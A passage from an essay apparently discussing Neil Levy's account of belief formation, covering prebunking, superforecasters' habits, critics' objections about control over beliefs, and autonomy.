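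Another proposal is to teach people skills instead of steering them. Levy doubts that lessons in open-mindedness or humility would achieve much, and would rather change what people's surroundings reward. But he accepts that people can learn some useful methods. He thinks "superforecasters", who predict political events better than experts, owe much of their success to habits such as asking how often similar events have happened. Ruth could learn to ask who set a default and what they gain from it, which takes far less knowledge than calculating a contribution rate. The fake badge shows the limits of such questions, since she did check whether the site was independent.

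Teaching can also involve some steering. McKenna describes "prebunking", in which people see a misleading argument together with a refutation before they meet it elsewhere. For instance, they might read that human carbon dioxide emissions are tiny compared with natural ones, and then learn that human emissions still upset a natural cycle that was in balance. This gives people a reason they can examine for themselves, but someone still has to decide which arguments to warn them about.

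### How much control people have

Levy's critics also say that he leaves people too little control over what they believe. Kathleen Murphy-Hollies and Chiara Caporuscio object that, on his account, having reliable sources is a matter of luck, and Levy accepts this. Gadsby argued that people can at least choose their sources, but Levy replies that they choose based on what they already believe, so someone who trusts a bad source sees no reason to replace it. In his view, it is nearly true that beliefs happen to people. He admits that this makes it hard to hold people responsible for their beliefs, and counts that as an advantage.

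This fits awkwardly with the importance he gives to autonomy. He can say that people govern themselves by responding to reasons, and needn't control which reasons they meet. But he thinks bad reasons damage autonomy, so Ruth's autonomy depends largely on whoever arranges the information around her. That makes the choice of designers far more important than his short discussion of it suggests. He is also "deeply pessimistic" about whether anyone can do much to stop people who pollute on purpose.

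He does describe one way people come to see through what those in authority tell them. Following the philosopher Charles Mills, he suggests that Black Americans living under segregation could compare experiences and test ideas with people they had good reason to trust. White women found this harder because they lived apart from one another. On a much smaller scale, Ashby's staff are more likely to find out what is wrong with 3 per cent if they can talk to one another, or to a union that has seen other firms' forms, because either would give them evidence that Ashby doesn't control.
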